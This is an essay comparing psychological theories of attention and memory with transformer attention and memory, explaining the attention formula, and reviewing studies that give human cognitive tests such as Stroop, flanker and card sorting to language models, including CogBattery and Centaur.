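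In Robert Desimone and John Duncan's theory of biased competition (1995), the things a person sees compete for processing in the brain rather than passing through a single filter, and anything that favours one of them can settle the competition. The encyclopedia illustrates this with Buridan's donkey, which starves halfway between two identical bales of hay because nothing favours either. An intention to go left or a ray of sunlight on one bale would save the donkey. Psychologists call the influence of goals "top-down" and the influence of striking stimuli "bottom-up". Past rewards can also bias attention.

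Under the encyclopedia's proposal, a person attends to something when they mentally select it in order to respond to it, for example by repeating it, reaching for it or memorising it. Selection alone is not enough, since light-sensitive cells in the eye respond only to certain wavelengths, yet we would not say that they attend.

In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) argue that psychologists should stop using "attention" to refer to a specific system. They list more than ten abilities that textbooks attribute to attention, including ignoring misleading information, searching for a target, doing several tasks at once and staying ready for an expected event. They think it very unlikely that one set of mechanisms provides all of these abilities, and experiments have separated most of them from one another.

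Critics also complain that "attention" names both a phenomenon and its explanation. Some psychologists use the word for a bottleneck in processing, and others for whatever helps people cope with the bottleneck. Saying that a driver noticed a cyclist because he was attending to her may then be an explanatory fiction in Skinner's sense.

Researchers also can't easily separate attention from the planning of actions. People get better at detecting an object of unusual size when they are preparing to grasp something, and at detecting one in an unusual location when they are preparing to point. After decades of experiments, neuroscientists still dispute whether the posterior parietal cortex guides attention or reflects what an animal intends to do.

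Many researchers keep the term anyway. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* treats attention as a foundational construct while accepting that it covers a wide range of phenomena. The encyclopedia's definition is also compatible with most of what Hommel and colleagues argue, because it describes what people do when they attend without specifying how many mechanisms make this possible.

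### Attention as an inner agent

"Attention selects the relevant voice" suggests that someone inside the listener's head hears both voices and picks one. To attend, that inner listener would need another listener inside it, and so on without end. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* argues that attending, deciding and rehearsing are things that persons do, so it is a mistake to model the mechanisms behind them on persons. It criticizes the "central executive", which directs the other components of working memory in some theories.

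The neuroscientist Richard Krauzlis avoids the regress by reversing the usual order of explanation. According to Guarino (2018), in *Krauzlis' Strange Inversion of Reasoning*, Krauzlis holds that attention is an effect of selection processes, not their cause.

Hommel and colleagues describe how midbrain circuits that humans share with fish could select a response without an inner agent. A fish that sees two threats can average the two escape directions and get away from both. If it averages the directions of two pieces of food, it swims between them and misses both, so its approach circuit has to let one response suppress the other. Groups of cells that inhibit each other can do this. The most active group suppresses the others, so no part of the brain has to compare the options and choose.

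### The attention formula

In a transformer, the calculation that does the selecting fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The input to a head is a table, X, in which each row is the running vector at one position in the text. The head multiplies X by each of three matrices of weights learned in training, which gives every position a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. Q, K and V are the tables of these vectors.

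QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of positions. For each score, the network multiplies the query at one position by the key at another, number by number, and adds up the products. The score is high when the query and key have large numbers of the same sign in the same places. In a model that generates text, the network then discards the scores for keys that come after the query.

The number of entries in each key is d. Adding more products tends to give a larger total, and for random vectors the total's typical size grows with √d, so the network divides by √d to keep the scores moderate.

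The softmax function turns the scores for each position into positive weights that add up to 1. It raises e, which is about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the weighted vectors.

Suppose an attention head is updating the vector at "it" in "The student chose the class because it was easy", and only three earlier words matter. The scores below are invented.

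| Word | Score | Weight | Doubled score | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class | 2 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.87 |
| student | 1 | 0.24 | 2 | 0.12 |
| chose | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.02 |

The first weight is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 7.39 divided by 11.11. If the value vectors for "class", "student" and "chose" start with 10, 4 and 0, the head's output starts with about 7.6. Doubling the scores raises this to about 9.1, which is closer to the 10 for "class".

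Doubling the scores shifts more of the weight to the highest-scoring word, which is also why the division by √d matters. If d is 64, the scores of 2, 1 and 0 were 16, 8 and 0 before the division, and softmax would have given "class" a weight above 0.999 and the other two words almost nothing.

*From Cognition to Computation* (Zhao, Xu and Gao, 2024) explains queries and keys as the transformer "asking questions" about some words and "looking up answers" in others. This helps people remember which is which, but it also suggests that each head contains a small agent, when the calculation needs only multiplication, addition and one exponential function.

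The name "attention" goes back to machine translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues were working with recurrent networks that translated long sentences badly because they encoded each sentence in a single fixed-size vector. They let the network compute a new set of weights over all the words of the original sentence for each word of the translation. They used the phrase "align and translate" in their paper's title and described the mechanism as a form of attention in the text. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and let each position in a text draw on other positions in the same text.

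Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Incomplete Bridge*, say that research on human selective attention inspired the attention mechanism, whereas Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, finds the relationship between the two "not always clear". Bahdanau and colleagues were trying to solve an engineering problem with long sentences, so their choice of the word "attention" is little evidence that attention heads work like human attention.

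### Comparing the roles of attention

Psychologists attribute several roles to attention, and a transformer may have a counterpart for some of them and not for others.

A head does select, but by degrees. In the example, "student" still contributes about a quarter of the result, which is closer to Treisman's theory, where the unattended stream is turned down, than to Broadbent's, where it is blocked. But when psychologists say that a listener attends to one voice, they mean that the whole person selects it in order to respond, whereas a head's weights are part of one calculation among thousands.

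The closest counterpart to Cherry's experiment would be to mix two stories in one prompt and ask the model to continue only the first. A model that succeeds is selective in the psychologist's sense. But a recurrent network without attention heads might also succeed, and a transformer might fail even though its heads compute weights as usual. Whether the heads explain the model's selective behaviour therefore has to be tested, which is easy to overlook because the mechanism and the behaviour are both called "attention".

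Softmax creates a kind of competition between words, because the weights add up to 1 and one word can gain only if others lose. Only the differences between scores matter, so 12, 11 and 10 give the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. But a head doesn't have to pick a single word. If two words have equal scores, it weights them equally and averages their values, so it would not get stuck like Buridan's donkey between two bales of hay. In this respect it resembles the circuit a fish uses to escape from two threats more than the one it uses to approach food. The program does something closer to the donkey's choice after the last layer, when it picks a single token from the probabilities, but that step isn't called attention.

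Attention in transformers is a poor match for the psychological idea of attention as a response to limited capacity. Lindsay defines attention as flexible control over limited computational resources. Broadbent proposed a filter because he thought capacity was limited, and he thought selection would be hard to explain in a brain with enough machinery to analyse everything. People do miss obvious things when they are busy, as in a well-known experiment where half of the participants counting basketball passes in a video did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Zhao and colleagues contrast this human limit with transformers, which can process all parts of the input in parallel if they have enough computing power. The history of the mechanism supports this contrast, because Bahdanau and colleagues introduced it to remove a bottleneck.

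The contrast is too strong, however, because a weighted average can create a limit of its own. Suppose a head has to pick one name from a list, and the right name has a score of 2 while every other name has a score of 0. With five names, the right one gets a weight of 0.65. With fifty, it gets only 0.13 and would need a score of about 3.9 to get half the weight. Training may well produce scores that large, so this calculation shows only how long lists could cause errors without any store filling up, not that they do.

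Zhao and colleagues also hold that goals control human attention, whereas a transformer's attention depends only on what it learned in training. This confuses two kinds of weight. Training fixes the matrices that produce queries and keys, but the attention weights also depend on the text, including any instruction in the prompt. An instruction such as "List the animals in this story" can change the queries at later positions, and so which words the heads draw on. Experimenters in psychology usually direct top-down attention with instructions too. The influence of training is more like the influence of past rewards on human attention.

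The position of an instruction matters because an attention head cannot draw on later positions. A question before a story can affect how the network processes the story, while a question after it can affect only what the network takes from the results. Psychologists vary the timing of cues in a similar way. In some experiments, an arrow points to a location before anything appears there. In others, people see an array of coloured circles, and an arrow points to where one of them was only after the circles vanish. The late arrow still improves memory for that circle.

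The formula still has no term for a goal. An instruction enters it through the same vectors as every other word, and nothing in the formula keeps the model on a task the way a person can stay on one for an hour despite distractions. Researchers can design a network with a separate goal signal. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes one for image recognition, in which the goal temporarily adjusts the network.

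In people, attention also affects later processing, since the brain processes a selected stimulus further and may lose the rest. A head's output similarly enters the residual stream, where later layers can use it. But a word with a low weight in one head is not lost, because the network still processes it at its own position and other heads can draw on it. A word with a high weight may also add almost nothing to the head's output if its value vector is close to zero. Partly for this reason, researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's answers.

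### Kinds of memory in people and transformers

Psychologists divide memory by how long it lasts and by what it contains. *Survey on Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (Khosla, Zhu and He, 2023) starts from Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin's 1960s model, in which information passes from a sensory store that lasts less than a second to a short-term store that lasts up to about a minute. Some of it then reaches a long-term store, where it may last for life. George Miller estimated that the short-term store holds seven chunks, give or take two. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch introduced their theory of working memory because people manipulate such information as well as hold it.

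Long-term memory includes episodic memory for particular events (such as one's last birthday), semantic memory for facts and word meanings, and procedural memory for skills such as cycling. Hommel and colleagues extend their criticism to these divisions, arguing that psychologists have kept adding memory systems to explain different kinds of performance but have learned rather little about the underlying processes.

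The context is the part of a transformer that people most often compare to working memory. Both hold information for the current task, and both lose it afterwards unless something else preserves it. But the context may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in exact order and without rehearsal. In this respect it resembles a printed page in front of a reader, which psychologists would not count as part of the reader's working memory.

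Khosla and colleagues base their comparison on attention heads, which select some words and can shift to others. The comparison captures how working memory is controlled but not its small capacity. The running vectors are a better place to look for a limited workspace, because they have a fixed size and hold the intermediate results of a calculation. If a model adds 47 and 85 without writing out any steps, something in those vectors has to carry the 1. When a model writes out its steps, the context stores them and works more like scrap paper.

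While a model generates text, the program usually saves the keys and values from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them. These contain much more than the words themselves, because they also reflect what the network has computed from the preceding text. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers each for the keys and values in every layer, the program saves 262,144 numbers per token. A query draws most strongly on the values whose keys match it, which resembles the way a cue helps a person recall something. Some researchers compare induction heads, a type of attention head that retrieves information in this way, with human episodic memory.

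A transformer's keys and values are stored to save time. If the program deletes them and runs the network again on the same context, it gets the same keys and values apart from small rounding differences. A person who loses a memory usually cannot recompute it. Anyone who uses stored keys and values to explain a network's behavior should therefore describe what the network does with them, since the context and the weights determine everything in the store.

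Khosla and colleagues compare a network's weights with long-term memory, which depends largely on the connections between brain cells. The match is closest for semantic memory. A model can say that Paris is the capital of France in any conversation, usually without any record of where the fact came from, and most people know it in the same way. However, the same weights also provide the model's grammar and arithmetic skills, so they do not correspond to semantic memory alone.

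People also keep adding to their long-term memory, partly during sleep, when the brain reactivates recent memories and links them to older knowledge. A model's weights change only if developers train it further, and it may then lose some abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Episodic memory has no single counterpart in transformers. A model can report that the user mentioned a sister before a brother, after reading each remark only once. This is memory for particular events in order, but it ends with the conversation. The weights last longer and may let a model recite a passage from its training text, but reciting the passage does not mean the model can recall processing it.

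Developers can close part of this gap with an external store, such as a file of notes from earlier conversations. A search program finds relevant notes and pastes them into the context. The notes last and can be created from a single conversation, but the model reads them as it would any other text it is given. Other designs put the store inside the trained system. A Neural Turing Machine, for example, has a table of numbers that a network learns to write to and read from, using attention weights over the rows. This is a stronger candidate for a memory, because training shapes what the network stores and when it overwrites stored information.

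### Borrowed names

Computer scientists have warned for decades against naming programs after abilities they hope the programs have. The best-known attack on the practice is McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), which gives the example of a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. McDermott writes that this researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead himself more than anyone (quoted in a later article by Melanie Mitchell, reproduced in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He advised the researcher to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implements part of understanding.

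McDermott's test is easy to apply to attention. "The head attends to 'class'" becomes "G0034 gives the fifth word a weight of 0.67", which is still true and useful. "The model got the answer wrong because it was not paying attention" becomes "The model got the answer wrong because of something in G0034", which shows how little evidence the original sentence contained. But renaming a part cannot settle whether it does what attention does in people. It may turn out to, and McDermott's "until proven innocent" allows for that.

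Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, point out that AI researchers took "learning", "memory", "neuron" and "attention" from the sciences of mind and brain, while psychologists and neuroscientists took "encoding", "channel", "capacity" and "information processing" from engineering. John McCarthy recalled inventing the name "artificial intelligence" when he needed money for a 1956 summer study, after an earlier collection titled "Automata Studies" had attracted papers mostly about automata.

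Broadbent's filter was part of this exchange, since he drew on the new theory of information in communication systems. *Human Attention as a Philosophical Problem* (2026) goes further, arguing that such scientific practices helped to make attention the object that psychologists study. Some of the likeness between human and machine attention may therefore come from the words used to describe them. If psychologists describe people as limited communication channels and engineers then describe networks in psychological terms, the two descriptions will sound alike even if no one has compared a brain with a network.

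Floridi and Nobre conclude that "attention" has at least two meanings, as "table" can mean furniture or rows of data, and may even be two unrelated words, like the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money. They call the similarities superficial and negligible, relying mainly on two Wikipedia definitions, one about weights for words and the other about concentrating awareness. But attention heads and people both give some information more influence than the rest, so the meanings are related and "table" is the better comparison.

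Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, see little risk in "memory", which has long had a separate technical meaning in computing, or in "learning", which is broad enough for both fields. They worry instead about rich psychological terms such as "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute mental states to others). Psychologists have argued for decades about when these terms apply even to animals, and have developed strict tests for them.

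One of Shevlin and Halina's examples is a network that learned to predict how simple agents would move around a grid. It passed a version of the false-belief test, in which an observer must predict what someone with a mistaken belief will do. Psychologists would say that the network predicted behaviour from past behaviour without attributing beliefs to anyone. Shevlin and Halina think this makes the result more interesting, because it shows that a system can pass the test without theory of mind.

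One of their other two reasons is that readers may infer too much from a psychological term. Calling a program an "intrinsically motivated agent" may suggest that it has desires or even moral responsibility. The other is that a familiar word may keep researchers from noticing what is new about a system. Image-recognition programs can outperform people on some medical scans yet make mistakes no person would, such as taking a toaster for an emu, so a new term might describe them better than "perception".

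"Attention" is not on their list of rich terms, but by their reasoning it should be, since psychologists still disagree about what it is. An engineer can safely use "memory" to mean storage, but it is not safe to explain a model's errors by its limited working memory, because that phrase comes from a theory about people. Researchers often connect language models to psychology. Jiang and colleagues collected 3,962 papers on language models from leading AI conferences and one journal, and 1,006 of them cited at least one psychology publication.

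### When extending a word works

Scientists have often given an old word a new use without confusing anyone for long. Horsepower is one of Floridi and Nobre's examples. James Watt wanted to sell steam engines to people who used horses, so he measured the work of horses in mines and found that one could lift about 33,000 pounds by one foot every minute. An engine that works at this rate has one horsepower. People don't take the term to mean that engines resemble horses in other ways, because its definition carries over only the rate of doing work, which anyone can measure in both.

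The meaning of "alcohol" changed more. The word comes from an Arabic word for a fine metallic powder that people wore as eyeliner. Alchemists came to use it for any refined essence, and later it meant the spirit in fermented drinks. Chemists now use it for a family of compounds that share a particular group of atoms. The original meaning is gone, and the current one is based on what chemists discovered about the structure of these compounds.

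These cases are good evidence that a psychological word can apply to a machine. They also suggest transferring one role at a time, without assuming the others. In a 1979 passage quoted in *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI*, McCarthy similarly proposed ascribing mental qualities to machines "separately from each other instead of bundling them in a concept of mind".

By this rule, a researcher may say that a head attends more to "class" than to "student" and mean only that the weights are 0.67 and 0.24. Saying that the model missed a name because its attention was overloaded also implies limited capacity, one of the roles that match least well. To support that claim, the researcher could test whether the weight on the right name falls as the list gets longer, and whether raising that weight restores the correct answer.

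## Evidence from psychological tests given to language models

Measuring how much weight a network gives a name requires access to the inside of the network. Many researchers instead give language models tests that psychologists designed for people, and draw conclusions about attention or memory from the answers.

One of the best-known psychological tests is the Stroop task, which John Ridley Stroop described in 1935. A person sees colour words in coloured ink and has to name the ink's colour. When "red" appears in green ink, people take longer to say "green" and occasionally say "red". The usual explanation is that adults read words automatically, so they have to hold back the word to name the colour. Psychologists count holding back a habitual response as part of executive control, the processes that keep thought and action directed at a goal.

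### Turning a human test into text

In the Stroop test, people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. A text-only model cannot see ink, so *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ink with a written label, which the model has to report instead of the colour word. The label and the word can still conflict, but both are now written colour names, so the model has to work out from the instructions which one to report, whereas people can easily tell ink from a word.

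Psychologists measure many of these effects in reaction times. A network that answers with a single token has no comparable measure, because it does about the same amount of calculation for easy and hard questions of the same length. Researchers therefore count errors or measure the probability the model gives to the right answer, although in people errors are often only a small part of the effect.

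Giving a test as text removes the need to control a movement. In the go/no-go task, people press a key quickly for one colour and must not press it for another (the no-go trials). They wrongly press it on about 21% of the no-go trials. A model writes PRESS or WITHHOLD instead, and none of the nine largest models in CogBattery made this error. This is weak evidence of self-control, because a model has no movement to stop. People also usually get practice trials, which models often do not get.

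Memory tests change more than other psychological tests when they are given to language models. A person who hears a list of digits has to repeat it from memory, but a model's digits stay in its context. A twenty-minute delay is replaced by a line of text announcing a new stage of the test. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) asked six models to repeat 50 digits. All six were almost perfect, while people can typically repeat about seven, and the researchers conclude that models have a larger working memory than people. But the models only had to copy digits that were still in the context, which is why Hou and colleagues do not treat their own digit tests as estimates of capacity.

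Repeating digits backwards is a better test because the model cannot simply copy the sequence. With 15 digits, the six models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 83%.

### Colour words and word lists

Hou and colleagues gave 13 tasks to 54 open-weight models, which ranged from 0.36 billion to 141 billion parameters. All but three of the models answered without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers compared the models' results with published results from people who had taken the original tests.

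| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop accuracy, word and colour match | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| Stroop accuracy, word and colour conflict | 92.5% | 55.5% |
| Conflict trials on which the answer was the word | 4.2% | 37.6% |
| Words recalled from a list of 16, first trial | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| Change in words recalled per further trial | +1.5 | −0.3 |
| Unlisted words given in cued recall | 1.1 | 19.2 |

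In the Stroop task, the word itself influenced the models' answers. The models were wrong on 44.5% of conflict trials, and about five-sixths of those wrong answers were the word. If they had guessed among, say, three colours, only about half of their wrong answers would have been the word.

It is less clear that the models failed to hold back a habit. A model that misunderstood the instructions and always reported the word would get every matching trial right and every conflict trial wrong. Hou and colleagues therefore point out that good performance on matching trials does not show that a model understood the task. One way to test for a habit would be to ask for the word instead of the colour. A model with a strong habit of reporting the word should then do well, while a model that mixes up the two colour names should still make mistakes.

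The nine models with at least 27 billion weights gave the word about 9 percentage points more often than people did, compared with 33 points for all 54 models. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to large models, and Hou and colleagues did not test any closed models.

In the word-list task, people hear the same 16 words five times and recall as many as they can after each reading. The models recalled nearly twice as many words as people on the first trial. When the list is still in the context, this does not show that models have better memory, and their lack of improvement does not show that they are unable to learn. At the average rates in the table, people would recall about 13 words by the fifth trial and models about 12, so a researcher who recorded only that trial would find little difference between them.

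The most puzzling result is that the models each gave about 19 words that were not on the list. People add few such words, and when they do, a psychologist may suspect that their memory of the list has faded. Fading cannot explain the models' additions, because the list was still available to them.

### Tests of attention

In the flanker task, people respond to the middle item of a row and ignore the items on either side. De Langis and colleagues asked models about rows of letters such as B B C B B, in which B and C call for different answers. The models were right 40% to 60% of the time on such rows, compared with 93% to 96% for people. De Langis and colleagues infer that models have weak attentional control, meaning that they are poor at prioritizing relevant information and suppressing distractions.

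Random guessing between the two possible answers would also give about 50%. The outer letters may have misled the models, or the models may have failed to find the middle letter, which a person sees at a glance but a language model may have to find by counting. Rows whose letters all call for the same answer cannot separate these explanations, because any letter gives the right response. In one case, a model's written reasoning suggested that the middle letter might be the third in the sequence and not the exact centre, which sounds more like trouble with counting.

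Writing out the reasoning helped a great deal. An ordinary version of Llama with 8 billion weights got 47% of the conflicting rows right, and a version trained to reason before answering got 91%. People respond more slowly when the letters conflict, and psychologists use the flanker task mainly to measure this slowing. The closest thing these models have to a reaction time is the length of their reasoning, which often ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens but was equally long whether or not the letters conflicted.

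Hou and colleagues found a much smaller flanker effect in their models. Conflicting symbols raised errors by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people, a difference that could be due to chance. But only 18 of the 54 models did better than guessing even when all the symbols pointed the same way. In those 18, conflict raised errors by about 32 points more than in people. A model that is already guessing cannot get much worse when the symbols conflict, so the weakest models lowered the average effect.

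In *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) gave models increasingly long lists in the colour Stroop task. According to Neuroscience News, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% on very short lists to 15% on lists of 40 words. The researchers conclude that executive control "is lacking in artificial attention architecture". Patel told PsyPost, in *Advanced AI models suffer a near total collapse on classic psychology test*, that the task is "fitting because the success of LLMs rests on the transformer's attention mechanism".

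Attributing the failures to attention heads confuses the two meanings of "attention". The experiment varied the list but not the attention heads, so it cannot show that the heads caused the failures. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic Stroop psychological test* reports that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode can do the task flawlessly by writing and running a program. Whether that counts as passing depends on whether the claim is about the network alone or the network with its tools.

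Luo (2025) gave similar conflict tasks to 108 models that process both images and text, and took the results to suggest "emergent cognitive mechanisms for executive functions". Another group of researchers concluded from conflict tasks that executive control is missing. Performance on these tasks does not settle which conclusion is right.

### Interference from familiar meanings and old values

A better-controlled version of the Stroop task uses word meanings instead of colours. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models a prompt that defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" favours "hospital". A neutral prompt gives the same definition to a word with weaker associations, such as "class". Because "forest" is the right answer and "hospital" the competitor in both prompts, the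 general frequency of those two words can't explain a difference between the results.

Wang scored each prompt by how strongly the model prefers the right answer:

S = log P(forest) − log P(hospital)

Interference = S(neutral prompt) − S(conflict prompt)

One small Gemma model had an average neutral score of 16.64 and an average conflict score of 8.03, so the interference was 8.61. A score of 8.03 means that the model assigns "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", compared with about 17 million times in the neutral case. The right answer is more probable in both cases, so counting errors would have missed the effect.

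Average interference was positive in all 11 models that Wang tested. For three of the four kinds of redefinition, it also tended to be larger when the model had a stronger preference for the competitor in a separate prompt that contained no new definition. The exception was opposites, such as defining "small" as "big", which Wang considers the closest match to the original Stroop task.

"Interference" here is an intervening variable, since the equation defines it exactly. Wang calls the comparison with the Stroop task methodological, and does not claim that anything in the models corresponds to what happens when people see coloured words. Measuring the ordinary association separately also makes the explanation harder to dismiss as circular.

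Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, draw a stronger conclusion from a related experiment. Proactive interference occurs when older information disrupts memory for newer information, as when a driver walks to yesterday's parking space. People with a larger working memory tend to resist it better. Wang and Sun gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Braque" and later "visual art: Pollock", then asked for the latest value in each category. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400.

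Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same number of percentage points. When there were few updates, wrong answers were mostly values that the same category had held shortly before its last one. With more updates, they were older values, and eventually many had never appeared. People also make such errors, but their accuracy stops falling after a certain number of updates.

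More updates also make the text longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. The stream always contained all 46 categories, but the number the model had to track varied. A Llama 4 model was nearly perfect when tracking two categories and got fewer than 5% right when tracking all 46, so length alone cannot explain the decline.

Telling the models to forget earlier values barely helped and caused new errors, because models then often gave values from just before the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange in the middle of the stream helped more. In this exchange, a user asked for the current values, an assistant answered, and the user announced a new task. With it, a Gemini model did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45.

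Wang and Sun infer that language models have a limited capacity for resisting interference, which they compare to human working memory. The wrong answers support interference over a simple loss of information, since a model that had lost the values would not keep producing old ones from the right category. The limited capacity is harder to establish. As older values accumulate, an attention head can give less weight to the latest one, which could also produce a gradual decline in accuracy without any memory store filling up.

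Crowding does not explain the fixed-length result, though, because each category has the same number of old values whether the model has to report two categories or 46. Something about handling many categories at once makes the task harder, which is the best evidence in the study for a shared limit. But tracking more categories also meant writing more answers. Psychologists separate these demands by telling people to remember everything and then asking about one item. If a model told to track 46 categories still failed when asked for only one, the limit would more likely be in tracking than in reporting.

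### The charge of behaviourism

Critics have said that this research revives behaviourism. In *Language Models are not Intelligence Models*, Roitblat argues that the models themselves are stimulus-response machines. The context is the stimulus, the next token is the response, and in his view the layers between them contain only statistical summaries of how tokens go together. He also accuses enthusiasts of the fallacy of concluding that a model is intelligent because it passes a test that an intelligent system would pass. The model might have passed by memorising the answers.

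Roitblat's description of the models goes too far. He writes that a model has to learn each association between a context and a token independently, though he allows some generalisation to similar contexts. The training text very probably never taught any model to continue a glossary in which "doctor" means "forest", yet the Gemma model strongly preferred "forest". Models can evidently use a definition they have just received. The model's answer is a complicated function of tokens, as Roitblat could point out, but people's answers may also be a complicated function of what they hear and have heard before, so we still need to know what procedure computes the function.

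Passing a psychological test can be evidence that a language model has the ability being tested, though it does not prove it. If the questions are new, memorisation is a much less likely explanation for the result.

Defenders of psychological testing tend to stress how much we can discover from the behaviour of systems that nobody designed in detail. In 2023, Thilo Hagendorff proposed "machine psychology", in which researchers treat language models as participants in psychological experiments. Trott's *In cautious defense of LLM-ology* defends a research programme that borrows constructs and methods from psychology and linguistics but aims to find out how models work internally. Using behavioural evidence does not by itself make either approach behaviourist.

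Several of these studies have nearly the opposite fault, because they name an inner cause too readily. A "working memory bottleneck" is an explanatory fiction in Skinner's sense if the only evidence for it is the errors it is meant to explain. De Langis and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show what happens inside the models, but they also write that models may lack the "executive mechanisms" for using their memory well.

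### What error patterns can show

Behavioural tests can support one account of a system's inner workings over another. Psychologists often look for a dissociation, in which one ability is impaired while another is intact. If one patient can repeat a list of digits but can't learn new facts, and another has the reverse problem, a single memory system is unlikely to explain both cases.

De Langis and colleagues gave language models a card-sorting task. Players have to discover from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Healthy adults get about 77% right. The models, given instructions adapted from those for people, got between 12% and 41%. Psychologists use the task to measure cognitive flexibility, so the low scores might suggest that the models are inflexible.

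An inflexible player, however, would keep using the old rule after it changed. The models did this in at most 10% of their responses, about the same as healthy adults, and most of their errors fitted neither the old rule nor the new one. They seem not to have settled on a rule at all. The total score alone could not have distinguished this problem from inflexibility.

Hou and colleagues found a different kind of dissociation when they asked models to answer general-knowledge questions and state their confidence. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, a model stated higher confidence in the right one about 57% of the time, counting ties as half. For people, the figure was 71%. When the researchers instead compared the probabilities that models had assigned to their answers, which was possible for 41 models, the figure rose to 76%. The probabilities therefore carried information about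 correctness that was largely missing from the models' stated confidence. The claim that models have "poor metacognition" would not, by itself, predict this difference.

### Does the test measure the construct?

In 1955 Paul Meehl and Lee Cronbach set out the idea of construct validity. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. Researchers can't compare a test of working memory directly with working memory, so they look at how its results relate to other results. Two tests of working memory, for example, should usually agree with each other more closely than either agrees with a test of social reasoning.

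Tests that meet this standard in people may fail it in language models. Hou and colleagues tested this by predicting each model's score on one task from its general performance on the other twelve. They then added the model's scores on tasks from the same psychological group, such as the other working-memory tasks, to the prediction. This reduced the prediction error by only 3%, which could be due to chance. They also tried all 600,600 ways to divide the tasks into groups of the same sizes, and about one in seven did at least as well as the psychologists' groups.

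Digit span and the n-back task, which are both supposed to measure working memory, correlate at 0.32 in people and 0.08 across the models. This doesn't show that models have no working memory, because the tasks agree only modestly in people too, and the overall difference in how the tasks cluster in people and models could be due to chance. But a model's long digit span gives little reason to expect it to do well on the n-back task.

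Contamination is another problem, because classic psychological tests appear in textbooks, articles and websites, and a model may have seen the questions and answers in training. It may also have read how people usually respond, and could then reproduce a human bias without the process that causes it in people. Hou and colleagues used some published test items unchanged and did not test for contamination. Wang and Sun drew random words for each run, which makes it nearly impossible for a model to have memorised the answers.

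Small changes in wording can also affect test results more than the construct being tested. In one CogBattery task, a model classifies a string of letters and then bets one or two sweets on its answer. People can use the larger bet when they feel more certain, but 37 of the 54 models always bet the same amount. Hou and colleagues retested 51 models with the bets labelled A and B, and also swapped the labels. Thirty models chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever bet it stood for. Most of the constant betting therefore seems to reflect a preference for a label rather than a lack of confidence. De Langis and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by using 30 versions of their prompts, though these cover only a small part of the wordings a researcher might have used.

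An article by the psychologist Anna Ivanova in *Nature Human Behaviour* lists 14 methodological considerations for testing the cognitive abilities of language models, according to Georgia Tech, where she works. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf have warned about a bias toward treating human ways of doing things as the standard. Researchers may conclude that a model lacks an ability when some other demand of the test caused it to fail. They may also deny that a model has an ability because it uses a different method from people.

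Andrew Lampinen describes an unfair comparison in an earlier study, which found that people handled complicated nested sentences better than language models did. The people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did at least as well as people had. Comparisons can also be unfair to people, as when they must remember digits that remain in the model's context. Nobody gave CogBattery's text versions to people, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the changes to the tests.

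### Predicting people with Centaur

A network that behaved enough like people across many tests might seem to share their psychology. Marcel Binz and colleagues came closest to this with Centaur, described in *Nature* in 2025. They further trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over ten million choices. Given the instructions for an experiment and one person's choices so far, Centaur predicts that person's next choice.

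The model did well at predicting the behavior of people whose data the researchers had held back from training. In nearly every experiment, it predicted behavior better than the models psychologists had designed for the task. It also did well when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option to a choice between two.

A psychologist's model of a person's choices might contain a learning rate, which determines how much one disappointing result lowers the person's expectations. If the model predicts well, the learning rate may correspond to something in the person. Centaur also predicts well, but this does not show which of its billions of weights, if any, correspond to a learning rate, a memory or any other construct, alone or in groups. Its success shows that people's choices contain a great deal of regularity.

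Critics have found cases where Centaur does not behave like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with a misleading command to keep giving the same response. A participant who understood the command would have obeyed it, but Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices fairly well in some tasks. It may have relied on patterns in the sequence of choices, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice, rather than on the instructions.

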